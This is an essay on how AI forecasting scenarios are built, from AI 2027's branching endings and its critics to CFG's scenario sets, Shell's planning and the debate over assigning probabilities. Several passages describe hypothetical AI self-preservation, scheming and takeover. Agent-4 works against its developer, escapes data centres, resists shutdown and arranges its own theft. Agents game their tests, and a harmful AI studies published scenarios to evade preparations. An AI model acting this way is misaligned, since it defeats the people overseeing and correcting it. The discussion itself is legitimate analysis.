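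Suppose she puts the fork at the second detail instead, so that the AI system acquires its unintended goal in one branch but not in the other. If the new branch has five more details of its own, also at 70% each, its chance is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7⁵, or 3.5%. Adding the original 8.2% again gives a total of 12%. When the branches are equally detailed, the position of the fork doesn't affect the total.

Two stories that fork late might share six details, including a government letting an AI system run the power grid. A reader who thinks no government would do that rejects both endings at once. If the stories fork early and share only one other detail, she can still consider the second branch. An early fork also shows her futures that the original story left out, and her view of the total risk depends mostly on those.

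Forks make a story longer. The late fork needs eight passages, six shared and two separate, while the early fork needs thirteen. Adding more forks soon becomes impractical. Forks at three of the seven steps would cover 24% of futures and require eight endings, and covering every future would require 128. One compromise is to write several stories with different premises and fork each one late. The European think tank CFG does this with separate scenarios that each have two endings.

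*AI 2027* also has an early fork, in a game based on the scenario. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people, which the project had run more than 30 times. It starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has built an AI system that programs better than any human and China has stolen it. The project's team chose that moment because it is the last one in the story that feels to them "anywhere close to a robust prediction". After that, governments would consider extreme moves. No two games go the same way. Sometimes the AI follows human intentions and sometimes it doesn't, sometimes China invades Taiwan, and a few games have ended in a world war.

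The written story branches six months later than the game. Some of the most doubtful events in the shared storyline happen in those six months, including the discovery that Agent-4 is working against OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a note that it is very plausible such scheming would go unnoticed.

That doubt affects the slowdown ending much more than the race ending. If nobody catches Agent-4, there is no memo and no vote, so the slowdown ending cannot begin, but Agent-4 could still take over much as it does in the race ending. Even a reader who accepts the 60:40 split at the vote therefore has no reason to apply it to futures that don't follow the shared storyline up to the vote, where the odds of a good outcome may be quite different.

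### When two endings look like advice

The day after publication, a blogger named Sergey, who broadly agreed with the forecast dates, argued in *LessDoom* that most people will read a document with two endings, one in abundance and the other in human extinction, as a serious policy endorsement whatever disclaimers come with it. He added that the endings omit the main drawback of slowing down, which in his view is a much greater chance that Chinese companies win. He wrote that anyone who wants to discuss an American slowdown seriously should also write the scenario in which Chinese companies win.

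*AI 2027* anticipated the first half of this objection. Its introduction states that it is not a recommendation, and at the fork it refers readers to an appendix with a title to the same effect. It also raises the drawback Sergey has in mind, since the committee's debate centers on DeepCent being two months behind. But the drawback appears only as an argument, and OpenBrain does not suffer it in the ending where it slows down.

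Disclaimers can't fully remove the impression that the story is giving advice, because that impression comes from the choice of endings. The committee can carry on or slow down, and either decision can end well or badly, which makes four combinations, not counting a Chinese victory. *AI 2027* includes only two of them, one in which OpenBrain carries on and nearly everyone dies and one in which it slows down and people survive. A reader who sees only those two will naturally conclude that the vote decides the outcome. A third ending, in which the committee slows down and loses anyway, would have weakened that impression more than another disclaimer.

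One of Sergey's readers disputed how serious the downside was. The reader argued that slowing down gives a rival room to slow down too, and that Chinese leaders may be less eager to race than Americans assume. The reader also argued that if an AI system is out of everyone's control, it makes little difference which country built it. These are reasons to think a Chinese victory is less likely or less important, but Sergey's complaint was that readers never see that outcome and so can't judge it for themselves.

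### A hopeful ending that needs luck

Max Harms thinks the race ending is the only realistic path in AI 2027. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that gives only his own views, he says the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He doesn't object to exercises in hope, and has written one himself, but he thinks authors should label them clearly.

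Some of his doubts are about Agent-4. He argues that it would foresee the risk of a shutdown, partly because it would have read *AI 2027*, and would escape from OpenBrain's data centres as a precaution. He also doubts that the American and Chinese leaders would take misalignment as seriously as they do in the scenario. He expects that if one country rolled back its most advanced systems, the other would overtake it, and that if both did, enthusiasts would take the technology to a third country. He finds it hard to believe that an American election would pass with so little partisan conflict over AI.

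The AI Futures Project's reply to Harms listed eight of his criticisms, on subjects from Chinese progress to humanoid robots, but not this one. The same post does include a closely related question from Wei Dai, another commenter, who had asked why Agent-4 lets OpenBrain lock its shared memory when it could easily have known that the researchers had caught it. Kokotajlo called this a good objection and said he had considered it before publication. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but weaker at office politics, or that the committee might act before Agent-4 finds out. He added that readers who think Agent-4 could have talked its way out, as it does in the race ending, could treat the point as an objection to the plausibility of the slowdown.

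On AXRP, Filan asked Lifland whether humanity gets luckier in the good ending than it should, and Lifland agreed. He thought all the authors would accept that the people in that ending could not be confident of success. They "barely got by", with a little more time but still moving much too fast.

The concession makes the hopeful ending less likely. The reader in the example gave a 2% chance to futures in which events follow the trunk and the committee slows down. If she thinks a few months would be enough in only a quarter of them, a slowdown that succeeds has a 0.5% chance and one that fails has a 1.5% chance. The failed slowdown is then three times as likely as the hopeful ending, but the story has no ending for it.

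An unconvincing ending may also fail to make readers less sure of the other ending, just as the implausible Marlins alternative failed to reduce confidence in the baseball study. A reader who shares Harms's view of the slowdown ending may be as sure of disaster after reading both endings as if she had read only the disastrous one. She may even be surer, if she concludes that the authors tried to imagine a way out and needed miracles to find one.

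### Changing the story before the fork

*AI 2027* offered $2,500 for each high-quality alternative scenario, to encourage other people to write the versions it had left out. It named three earlier works by other writers as examples of the expected quality. Its website also linked to an extra branch that David Abecassis, an early adviser, had already written. But Lifland told AXRP that the response had disappointed him, especially given how much attention *AI 2027* received. Some people submitted alternative scenarios, but these "weren't as exciting as we'd hoped". He said there had not been many high-quality works building on the original, though he did not give a number.

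*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (Veld, 2026) is one substantial alternative to *AI 2027*, written by a researcher working with the team. The AI Futures Project published it on its blog on 11 January 2026. It deliberately changes two things about *AI 2027*. OpenBrain has two strong American rivals, each only a month behind, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Harms had raised both points against the original.

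In this story, Agent-4 expects that the researchers may catch it, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy, which then allies with DeepCent's own system. In late October 2027 the American president orders OpenBrain to terminate Agent-4. The same step makes a good outcome possible in the slowdown ending, but here it comes too late, because Agent-4 also has copies on computers around the world and is working out whether to seize power or bargain for a share of it.

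Veld kept the dates the same, reasoning that changing too many variables at once would muddy the analysis. This resembles an experiment, in which a researcher changes one thing and observes what follows. But Veld also lists smaller changes: AI is somewhat easier to align, the American government reacts more competently, and persuasion by AI systems plays a larger part. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the new outcome comes from the two main changes. The outcome is also only what the writer believes would follow, so it can reveal the writer's assumptions but not test them.

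Veld's story is in effect an early fork, because its changes begin in January 2027. OpenBrain cannot be both several months and one month ahead of its American rivals, so no future fits both stories. If a reader gave the trunk of *AI 2027* a 5% chance and gives Veld's exact story 1%, the 1% adds to the 5%. A new ending after the October vote would only have divided the 5% further. The reader must still accept 2027 as the date, but Veld argues that most of the same dynamics would appear in 2030 or 2035, since they depend more on how fast AI progress accelerates than on when the acceleration starts.

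### From a hopeful ending to a recommended plan

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published another long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. *AI 2040*, the announcement on the team's blog, calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every intellectual task, would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040 by agreeing to develop AI slowly and to let each other check that they are doing so.

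*Plan A* is a separate story, not a third ending to *AI 2027*. Scott Alexander, who worked on both, explains the set-up in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The story starts in a timeline similar to that of *AI 2027* and heading for the same kind of disaster, but the authors stipulate that this time the United States makes only good choices. Everyone else behaves as the authors think they really would, which includes trying to thwart America when that serves their interests.

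Before *AI 2040* came out, Filan suggested a comparison with the slowdown ending, and Lifland accepted it. In the slowdown ending, the team forecast what governments would do and relied on some wishful thinking about the technical problem. In the new scenario, they would do the reverse. *AI 2040* gives researchers about a decade to make AI safe, while the slowdown ending gave them a few months. The team had once tried and failed to write this more robust success. They could write it now because they no longer had to believe that the American government would behave as the scenario describes.

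They have also estimated how likely the plan is, which is easier than doing so for an exact story. They put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Kokotajlo also gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if such a plan is followed. Together, these estimates imply a chance of about 4–17% that the world follows such a plan and avoids catastrophe. They cover a broad class of futures, so the exact year-by-year story must be far less likely. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it was still good to recommend the right course to an audience that would probably not listen.

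The new form addresses much of Sergey's objection. The authors now say openly what they want, so readers don't have to infer it from which ending is happier. They also consider what happens if China cheats. Alexander reports their estimates that inspectors could locate about 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Readers may doubt those numbers, but *AI 2027* included no comparable estimates.

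The alternatives to the plan are in the document too. Timewell lists the others that the authors sketch beside Plan A:

| Plan | What it involves |
|---|---|
| B | Sabotaging China's AI programme |
| C | Spending some of America's lead on safety |
| D | Racing at full speed |
| S | Halting AI development indefinitely |

Plan D is much like the race ending of *AI 2027*, and Plan C is much like the slowdown ending. This supports the authors' earlier claim that the slowdown was not their recommendation, since they chose a different plan when they did recommend one. It also shows that presenting several branches takes less work if one is written in full and the rest are outlined. The risk is that readers remember the one told as a story. The list still has gaps. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that the authors never consider the American government taking over the AI companies, which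 he thought politically more likely than regulating them.

### Good and bad futures in a climate experiment

None of this shows how a pair of endings affects readers. One large experiment showed people a good and a bad future together, and its results look discouraging for hopeful endings. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) tested letters about climate change on American parents of children aged 15 or under. Each parent received two accounts of life in 2050, one in which the public had supported a package of climate policies and one in which it had rejected it. One group read the accounts as short factual reports, another as AI-written letters from a stranger living in 2050, and a third as letters that seemed to come from their own child, now grown up.

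The letters made parents feel more empathy for people living in 2050. They had no detectable effect on support for the policies or on donations to a tree-planting charity. But parents who read letters thought the good future less likely than parents who read reports did. On a seven-point scale, the difference was 0.42 points for the stranger's letters and 0.30 for the child's. Ratings of the bad future's likelihood did not change significantly.

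Powdthavee and colleagues compared letters with reports, and the parents in every group read about both a good future and a bad one. The experiment therefore cannot show whether pairing the two makes the good one harder to believe, though the researchers suggest that contrasting outcomes in a single message may have this effect.

There are two further reasons for caution. The researchers had not registered the analysis of likelihood in advance. They also excluded anyone who did not read both futures, as planned, which removed far more people from some groups than from others. Of the 2,422 parents who passed the quality checks, 659 remained in the report group, 515 in the stranger group and 480 in the child group. If the groups started out equal in size, about 82% of the report group stayed in, compared with 64% and 59% of the two letter groups. The letters were much longer than the reports,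 and parents willing to finish two of them may have differed from the rest in other ways, including how hopeful they were.

If the effect is real, it conflicts with the studies in which imagining an outcome made it seem more likely. The happy letters are full of vivid details, such as a hiker among butterflies in a former dustbowl and a wedding under newly planted trees. Parents may have found the letters too good to be true, as Harms did with the slowdown ending. This is a guess, because Powdthavee and colleagues did not measure whether people trusted the letters and asked only the third group how realistic the letter seemed.

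To test the branching format of *AI 2027*, researchers would have to vary which endings people read. They could give everyone the shared first part of the story, randomly assign each reader the race ending, the slowdown ending, both or neither, and then ask them all how likely they think a disaster is.

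## How scenario sets are built, and whether to give them probabilities

To build a scenario set, writers choose a few uncertainties and write a story for each of several ways these could turn out. They expect people to read the stories together, but the stories don't need a shared beginning, as the paths of a branching story do. Military and corporate planners used scenario sets for decades before anyone wrote them about AI, and most of those planners refused to say how likely each story was.

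### From nuclear war to the price of oil

*Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) traces the scenario method to Herman Kahn, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Kahn described several paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union and convinced the US Air Force that different sequences of events could end very differently. He stressed that the paths were hypothetical and gave them no probabilities.

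Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of the oil company Royal Dutch Shell later adapted scenarios for business. Kahn had described how events might unfold from the present, but Wilson and Wack described alternative states of the world at a future date, regardless of what led to them. Wilson's team gave probabilities to its four scenarios for the American consumer market. Wack's team gave none to its oil scenarios, and Wilson eventually accepted Wack's approach.

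In *Scenarios*, the first of two articles on Shell's experience, Wack (1985) admits that the early attempts failed. At Shell's French subsidiary he combined two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful, and whether France would open up its oil market. Two possible outcomes for each gave four scenarios, which suggested only obvious strategies that conflicted with one another. A broader set for the whole company did no better. Shell's managers were used to risking $5 million or $50 million on exploratory drilling with geology to guide them, but they had nothing comparable for judging the scenarios.

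Wack's team then looked for outcomes that only seemed uncertain. They studied how much oil each producing country had and how much extra income it could use. Iran's reserves would soon be shrinking, so it would want higher prices. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had reason to leave oil in the ground. No country had both enough oil to meet the world's growing demand and enough need for money to do so. A large price rise was therefore what Wack calls a predetermined element, something whose causes have already occurred but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. He compares it to a flood that is bound to reach towns along the Ganges a few days after heavy rain upstream.

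In 1972 the team presented six scenarios in two groups. In one group, the oil supply was disrupted around 1975. In the other, enough oil kept flowing, and the team used these scenarios to show managers how much would have to go right. The "three miracles" scenario required huge discoveries in every major oil region, producers willing to pump as much as consumers wanted, and no wars or accidents. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance of the necessary discoveries. If there were three regions and their outcomes were independent, the chance of success in all three would be 2.7%. Critics of frightening AI scenarios apply the same conjunction rule that Wack applied to this comforting one.

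Even so, no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres acted on what they had heard. Wack concluded that he needed to change the mental model of the business that managers use to make decisions, which he called their microcosm, and that a well-made document does not necessarily do this. In 1973 he dropped the reassuring scenarios and told each part of the company what the coming change meant for it. He told exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their drilling concessions, and refinery managers that their industry was about to become slow-growing. He also added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, so that the company could estimate how much it would regret preparing too early.

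According to Wack, the oil embargo of October 1973 convinced the remaining doubters. An embargo would have changed managers' minds anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the scenarios had achieved. Wack's two articles are among the most cited in the field, but Burt (2010) points out in *Revisiting and extending our understanding of Pierre Wack's the gentle art* that there has been little empirical research into his contribution. According to the business magazine strategy+business, most companies that write scenarios find it difficult to base decisions on them.

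### Two uncertainties, four futures

Wack's French exercise was an early use of the two-axis method. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning* describes scenario planning in general as identifying basic trends and uncertainties, then building a variety of futures from them. In the two-axis version, planners pick the two uncertainties that matter most to their decision, choose two possible outcomes for each, and write a story for each of the four combinations.

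Suppose a government is deciding how to regulate advanced AI. It could borrow the two main uncertainties in *The future of AI*, a 2025 scenario set from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. One is whether automated research makes AI improve rapidly or progress stays gradual. The other is whether a single developer dominates or many compete. The four stories in this table are invented.

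| | One developer dominates | Many developers compete |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | One company's AI systems do most of its research, and no rival can keep up. | Several companies automate their research within months of each other, and none dares to pause for safety tests. |
| Gradual progress | AI improves steadily, and most businesses come to depend on one supplier. | Cheap specialised models run on ordinary computers, and criminals use them too. |

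The government can now test its plans against each future. Stationing inspectors at the leading company would work well if one developer dominates, but much less well if a dozen others are close behind. Better protection for hospital computers would help in all four futures. An official who had read only the top-left story might have spent the whole budget on inspectors.

The four boxes in the table cover every future if the government defines "fast" and "dominates" precisely enough, but the four stories do not. If each story adds five details with a 70% chance each, it describes only 17% of the futures in its box. Together, the four stories then cover 17% of all futures, however the reader divides her probability among the boxes.

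The choice of axes also limits what the stories are about. Neither axis in this example concerns whether people can control the AI systems, so none of the four stories has to address it. Adding a third axis for control would fix this but would require eight stories instead of four, and a fourth axis would require sixteen.

### From 25 uncertainties to ten endings

For *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) wanted to include more uncertainties than a two-by-two table can hold, so it used morphological analysis, in which planners list the possible answers to every uncertainty and then consider all the combinations. CFG reports that its team began with 25 uncertainties that could change important decisions about AI, such as where to invest billions or whether to sign a treaty.

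The team then looked for uncertainties that were as independent of one another as possible. They set aside a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, a global economic crisis and a public backlash against AI as "upstream", because these mattered mainly through their effect on other uncertainties. They also set aside "downstream" consequences, such as job losses. They turned each of the remaining nine uncertainties into a yes-or-no question.

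| Uncertainty | What counts as "yes" |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI agents reliably carry out common office tasks of more than five steps |
| Automated AI research | AI agents are able to make AI research at least three times faster |
| Guardrails | Safeguards are good enough to prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | Developers have a method that reliably gives AI systems the developer's goals, even when humans can no longer judge the systems' work |
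| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors |
| Powerful open models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations |
| Escalating rivalry | The American and Chinese governments have both launched huge projects to win an AI race |
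| Safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, accept binding limits on AI development |

Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. All 25 would have had more than 33 million. Even 512 is far too many to write up, so the team went through pairs and triplets of answers and discarded every combination that contained one they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They give four rules:

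| What they discarded | Their reason | Combinations affected |
|---|---|---|
| No automated research and no scalable alignment | Alignment matters less if AI stays less capable | 128 |
| A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead, without a safety agreement | The answers contradict each other | 64 |
| Powerful open models without large-scale misuse | Futures with misuse matter more to policymakers | 128 |
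| Escalating rivalry without automated research | Governments would not race over weaker AI | 128 |

Some combinations break more than one rule. Together, the four rules remove 302 and leave 210. (For the third rule, the shorthand in CFG's account lists failed guardrails, which would remove the futures with misuse instead. The explanation beside it makes the intention clear, and the count is the same either way.)

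The team then sorted what was left into about ten groups of similar futures, which they call archetypes. If changing one answer made little difference to the decisions a policymaker would face, they merged the two versions. They wrote a year-by-year story for each group, using the same opening for stories that began in much the same way. Twenty outside experts, none directly affiliated with an AI company, commented on the drafts. The project ran from August 2024 to April 2025.

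The experts' feedback changed the set of scenarios as well as their details. In the first draft, an arms race between the United States and China led to open conflict. Some of the feedback suggested that a long, tense standoff was also possible, so the team wrote both as separate endings. The published set has five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff), each with two endings.

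Plateau, for example, has two endings that share a beginning. Progress slows because developers run short of good training data and AI agents learn to cheat on their automatic tests. In early 2027, the leading company stakes everything on one enormous training run. In the ending called "A bright winter", the run disappoints, investors pull out, and people get used to modest, cheap and useful AI. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds and a rival soon releases a comparable model for anyone to download. Outsiders remove its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

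### Futures that the set leaves out

Two of CFG's four rules for discarding futures are about relevance rather than probability. CFG dropped futures in which powerful open models are not misused, for example, but says explicitly that it did not do so because they were unlikely. Taken literally, the rule on alignment removes every future in which nobody has automated AI research to CFG's standard and nobody has a scalable alignment method, as was the case in April 2025. CFG probably meant only that scenarios about weaker AI need not deal with alignment.

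The rule on front-runners may exclude a more important future, in which a Chinese company is two years ahead of everyone. There would be a clear front-runner, and the leading American developer would be less than a year ahead of China. By CFG's definitions both answers are "yes", so the rule discards this future unless there is a safety agreement. If a "narrow US lead" instead means that America must be ahead, the answer on the US lead is "no", and a two-year Chinese lead falls into the same combination as a two-year American lead. Either way, the grid has no separate place for the outcome that Sergey complained was missing from *AI 2027*.

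Yes-or-no answers also ignore timing. Automated AI research counts as "yes" whether it arrives in 2027 or 2040, though governments would have far longer to prepare for the later date. Merging combinations into ten archetypes loses more than the filter does. If the 210 remaining combinations were equally likely, which they surely aren't, any ten would cover less than 5% of the probability. The set covers much more if each story stands for a group of similar futures, as CFG intended, but a reader who finds one detail of a story absurd may dismiss the whole group.

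CFG cites official uses of morphological analysis as further support for choosing the method. Norway had used it in security planning, and the British government used it to build its AI scenarios for 2030, which it published while CFG's project was under way. These examples suggest that governments find the method practical. But the method only organises the uncertainties its users put in, and neither CFG nor the British team could check its list of uncertainties against future events.

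### Why many planners leave probabilities out

CFG considered giving its scenarios probabilities but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead to it rather than which future was more likely. It did estimate other quantities, such as the yearly growth in computing power used for the largest training run, which starts at a factor of 2.5 in Plateau and 3.5 in Takeoff.

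According to one of his associates, Wack used to call probability analysis "an enemy to thinking". Millett summarises his successors' reasons for not giving scenarios probabilities, which were similar to his. The least likely future may need the most attention, but managers who see one scenario marked "most likely" may treat it as a prediction and neglect the rest. A probability also looks more precise than the judgment behind it. And teams can usually agree that a scenario is plausible, but rarely on how probable it is.

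These planners advise managers to treat all the scenarios in a set as equally likely. But treating four scenarios as equally likely still assigns each a probability of 25%, with no more evidence for that figure than for any other.

Shell itself did not follow the advice. In 1972 Wack's team considered its disruption scenarios the most likely, and a year later it treated a rapid price rise as certain, leaving open only when the rise would come, how large it would be and how people would react. Harvard Business Review (2013) nevertheless wrote that Shell's kind of scenario planning "has never really been about predicting the future". Shell's managers could act on the 1973 set partly because Wack had told them which scenarios to believe. CFG also judged likelihood whenever it rejected a combination as implausible.

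### How planners can estimate probabilities

Millett has worked on more than 100 scenario projects, most of them with probabilities, and he thinks assigning probabilities is often worth the effort. In his experience, managers favour the scenarios they find most interesting, even when planners tell them to treat all of them equally. Those scenarios tend to reflect the company's habits and wishful thinking. Having to estimate probabilities makes managers take a likely but unwelcome future seriously and explain their reasons to colleagues who can challenge them.

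At the Battelle Memorial Institute, an American research organisation, he used a technique called cross-impact analysis. Planners choose up to 24 uncertainties, each with two to four possible outcomes, and estimate a starting probability for every outcome. They then judge how much each outcome would raise or lower the chances of the others. A computer program uses these judgments to work out which outcomes occur together, and ranks the resulting scenarios by how often they come up.

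Two of CFG's uncertainties show why the second step matters. Suppose an analyst gives automated AI research a 50% chance and an escalating rivalry between the United States and China a 40% chance. If the two were independent, there would be a 20% chance of both rivalry and no automated research. But if she thinks rivalry is 70% likely with automated research and only 10% likely without it, the chance of that combination falls to 5%, even though the overall chance of rivalry is still 40%. CFG's fourth rule sets the chance of this combination to zero. Giving it a small probability would have kept it in the analysis without requiring anyone to write a scenario about it.

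Numbers are also easier to revise. In Plateau, AI progress has levelled off by late 2026, which has not happened. A reader who had given each of CFG's five scenarios 20% would now lower Plateau's probability and raise the others. She need not lower it to zero, since progress could still stall later. Without starting probabilities, she would know that the exact story was wrong but have no clear way to say how much to change her view of the other scenarios.

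Millett's evidence is his own experience, and he recommends probabilities only for organisations that have the time and money for the analysis and whose managers are comfortable with them. A team with a single afternoon may do better discussing four scenarios without probabilities.

### The dispute over climate scenarios

Climate scientists also argued in 2001 about whether to give scenarios probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, had recently published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 in its Special Report on Emissions Scenarios. The report said that nobody could assign likelihoods to the scenarios and that none was a best guess.

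Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, objected that people who want to combat warming must first assess how likely it is. His argument has four steps:

1. How much to spend on preventing a harm depends on how likely the harm is as well as how bad it would be.
2. People who use the scenarios therefore need probabilities.
3. If the authors provide none, users will make up their own.
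4. The authors know more about the scenarios than the users do, so their estimates would probably be better.

Evidence for the third step came soon after, in July 2001. Researchers wanted to estimate the odds of different amounts of warming, which required a probability for each scenario. They had none, so they assumed that 35 of the scenarios were equally likely.

Equal weights are a problem because they depend on how many stories the authors happened to write. Two of CFG's ten endings belong to Plateau, so a reader who weights all ten equally gives Plateau a 20% chance. If CFG had written a third ending for it, the same reader would give it 3 in 11, or 27%, without having learned anything about AI.

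The first step holds for some decisions but not others. Suppose the government in the earlier example can spend $1 billion on inspectors, who would prevent $4 billion of damage if one developer dominates and none otherwise. The inspectors are worth the money only if the chance of one developer dominating is above 25%, so the government has to estimate that chance. But if protecting hospital computers saves more than it costs in all four futures, the government can go ahead without any probabilities. CFG hopes to help policymakers find measures that are worth their cost in every future, but whenever money is short, policymakers will still face choices that depend on probabilities.

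Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied that researchers need to study all the potential outcomes and should not try to guess which is most likely. Nakicenovic had led the team that wrote the scenarios. The case for their view is that future emissions depend on choices people have not yet made, some of which they will make in response to the scenarios themselves. Researchers also cannot count how often similar centuries led to each outcome. Any probability would therefore be an expert's opinion, but readers would treat it like a weather forecast, which is based on thousands of past days, and prepare only for the most likely outcome. On this view, including probabilities would mislead readers more than leaving them out.

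Both premises about the future apply to AI, which has even fewer precedents. Expert opinion may still be useful, because someone who cannot tell a 30% chance from a 40% chance may be able to tell either from 1%. CFG relied on that ability to filter its combinations. The reasoning behind the separate claim about readers is inconclusive, since readers without numbers might just as easily settle on the most vivid story.

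The objection about choices is strongest when the reader is making the choice. A government deciding whether to sign a safety agreement gains little from hearing that the agreement has a 15% chance, since the figure is partly a guess about its own decision. It could use estimates of things it does not control, such as how soon AI systems will automate AI research, and of what would follow if it signed or refused. A scenario set could give numbers for both and leave the decision itself open, which would meet much of Schneider's demand without ignoring the objection.

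### One group writes the stories, another estimates the odds

The planners and climate scientists mostly assumed that any probabilities would come from the people who wrote the scenarios. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and a separate group, experienced in insurance, estimate how often each would happen and how much damage it would do.

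The idea comes from American terrorism insurance. In 2024 a federal programme asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The programme specified the street corner, the time of day, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. No such attack had ever happened, but the insurers could look up which buildings and workers they covered nearby.

In the AI version, an agency writes one such story and sends it to the estimators, who also track any real incidents while they work on it. The agency combines the estimates into a single risk figure, publishes the story with the numbers, and starts the next one.

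The basic calculation multiplies frequency by loss:

expected loss per year = expected number of events per year × average loss per event

Suppose the estimators think a certain kind of AI-caused blackout would happen once in 500 years and cost $50 billion, which adds $100 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst who relies only on past events will miss most of this. If she already counts 20% of it, her total is $80 million a year too low. The agency then adds up the figures for different kinds of catastrophe. Carpenter and colleagues keep a separate category for catastrophes that nobody has imagined, which their estimate does not cover. CFG's scenarios include no comparable reminder of how much may be missing.

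The American precedent supports only half of this plan. The federal programme asked insurers mainly for their losses, not for the likelihood of the bombing. Losses are easier to estimate because insurers have records of property and medical costs. The frequency of an unprecedented AI disaster is the kind of number that Grubler and Nakicenovic distrusted, and asking insurers to estimate it does not supply the missing data. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for events that have not occurred cannot be checked against reality.

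The conjunction problem comes up here as well. Estimators need details such as the city and the wind direction to work out the loss. But the chance of a bomb at one particular corner at 11 a.m. on one particular Tuesday is practically zero, and adding up such chances would make terrorism look harmless. The estimators need to know whether they are judging that bombing or any bombing like it. Carpenter and colleagues raise the related question of how much of a story's detail an estimator needs, but don't answer it.

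Having different people write the scenarios and estimate their probabilities is meant to protect against exaggeration, because estimators who did not write a story can look at it sceptically. This is plausible, but the judges in Koehler and Harvey's experiment, who saw only finished answers, trusted those answers more than the people who had produced them did. An insurer who receives one polished AI story is in much the same position. It might help to also send the estimators the writers' discarded drafts, or several competing stories at once.

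Carpenter and colleagues also consider what happens if the estimators are themselves too anxious. A single inflated estimate could then push the total past the level at which a regulator would ban or delay a technology. They support their proposal with a mathematical model and have not yet tried it with real writers and insurers.

They also foresee a problem that Shell's planners never had. An AI system with harmful goals could read published stories, learn what people are prepared for and do something else. They therefore suggest keeping some stories private, although this would make it harder for outsiders to check the estimates.

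## What experiments found when planners used several scenarios

The planners who disagreed about probabilities mostly agreed that working with several scenarios improves managers' judgment, but few researchers had tested this. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies, reported using scenario planning. Yet *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the literature and found only three experiments on whether the method changes managers' judgment. All three used students, and the two that measured confidence reached opposite conclusions.

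### Less confident or more

Researchers often measure confidence by asking forecasters for a range they are fairly sure will contain the true figure. People usually make these ranges too narrow, which is one form of overconfidence. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes an American manufacturer whose staff expected to sell between 23 and 35 units a day. The company designed a highly automated factory for that range, but a recession pushed sales well below 23, and the factory made enormous losses.

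Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple scenario development*, tested whether using scenarios widens people's confidence ranges. His MBA students chose strategic issues and forecast related figures, such as a profit margin or a market share, with a confidence range around each. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios.

In Schoemaker's explanation, scenario planning uses some biases, such as the conjunction fallacy, to counteract others, such as overconfidence. For example, a manager might think there is only a 1% chance that her company's market share will fall below 15%, when the real chance is 10%. She then reads a scenario in which a foreign rival arrives, starts a price war and takes a third of her customers. That exact story might have a 2% chance, but the details make it feel more like 10%. Her estimate of the chance that market share will fall below 15% is now roughly right, but because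 she overrated one story.

The two errors may not be the same size. If the story feels 30% likely to her, her estimate has gone from 9 points too low to 20 points too high.

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, found that reading scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts. In their study, 186 undergraduate psychology students read no scenario, one scenario or two, then forecast quantities such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate over the next fifty years. Students who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

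Phadnis and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the disagreement. The first is that only Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group. Schoemaker's students may have widened their ranges because they had more time to think, or because they guessed that an exercise about scenarios was supposed to make them less sure. We can't rule out these explanations without a group that answered twice and saw no scenarios. The second is that the students differed in how well they knew their topics. The MBA students chose topics they knew, while few psychology students know much about murder rates fifty years ahead, so a scenario may have given them their first reason to believe any particular number.

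The two studies' results may also conflict less than they seem to, because a person can give a wide range and feel very sure of it. Kuhn and Sniezek treated confidence and uncertainty as separate, and found that the number and type of scenarios affected participants' uncertainty. Schoemaker's ranges are closer to that measure of uncertainty than to the confidence ratings, which rose.

### Experts judging roads and ports

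Phadnis and colleagues ran their own tests with executives, government planners and academics who knew the subject. American transport agencies had invited these experts to advise on what to build for the next 30 years. The researchers wrote four scenarios using the two-axis method and held a one-day workshop at each of three agencies.

In the first two workshops, the experts said in advance whether the agency should make each investment, and how sure they were. The researchers then assigned each expert to one scenario at random, keeping a similar mix of organisations in every group. In the morning, the experts worked only with that scenario. They discussed what the region would need, divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful each would be, and vetoed one to three as wasteful. After lunch they watched videos of all the scenarios and compared the groups' votes. They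 answered the original questions again after the morning session and at the end of the day.

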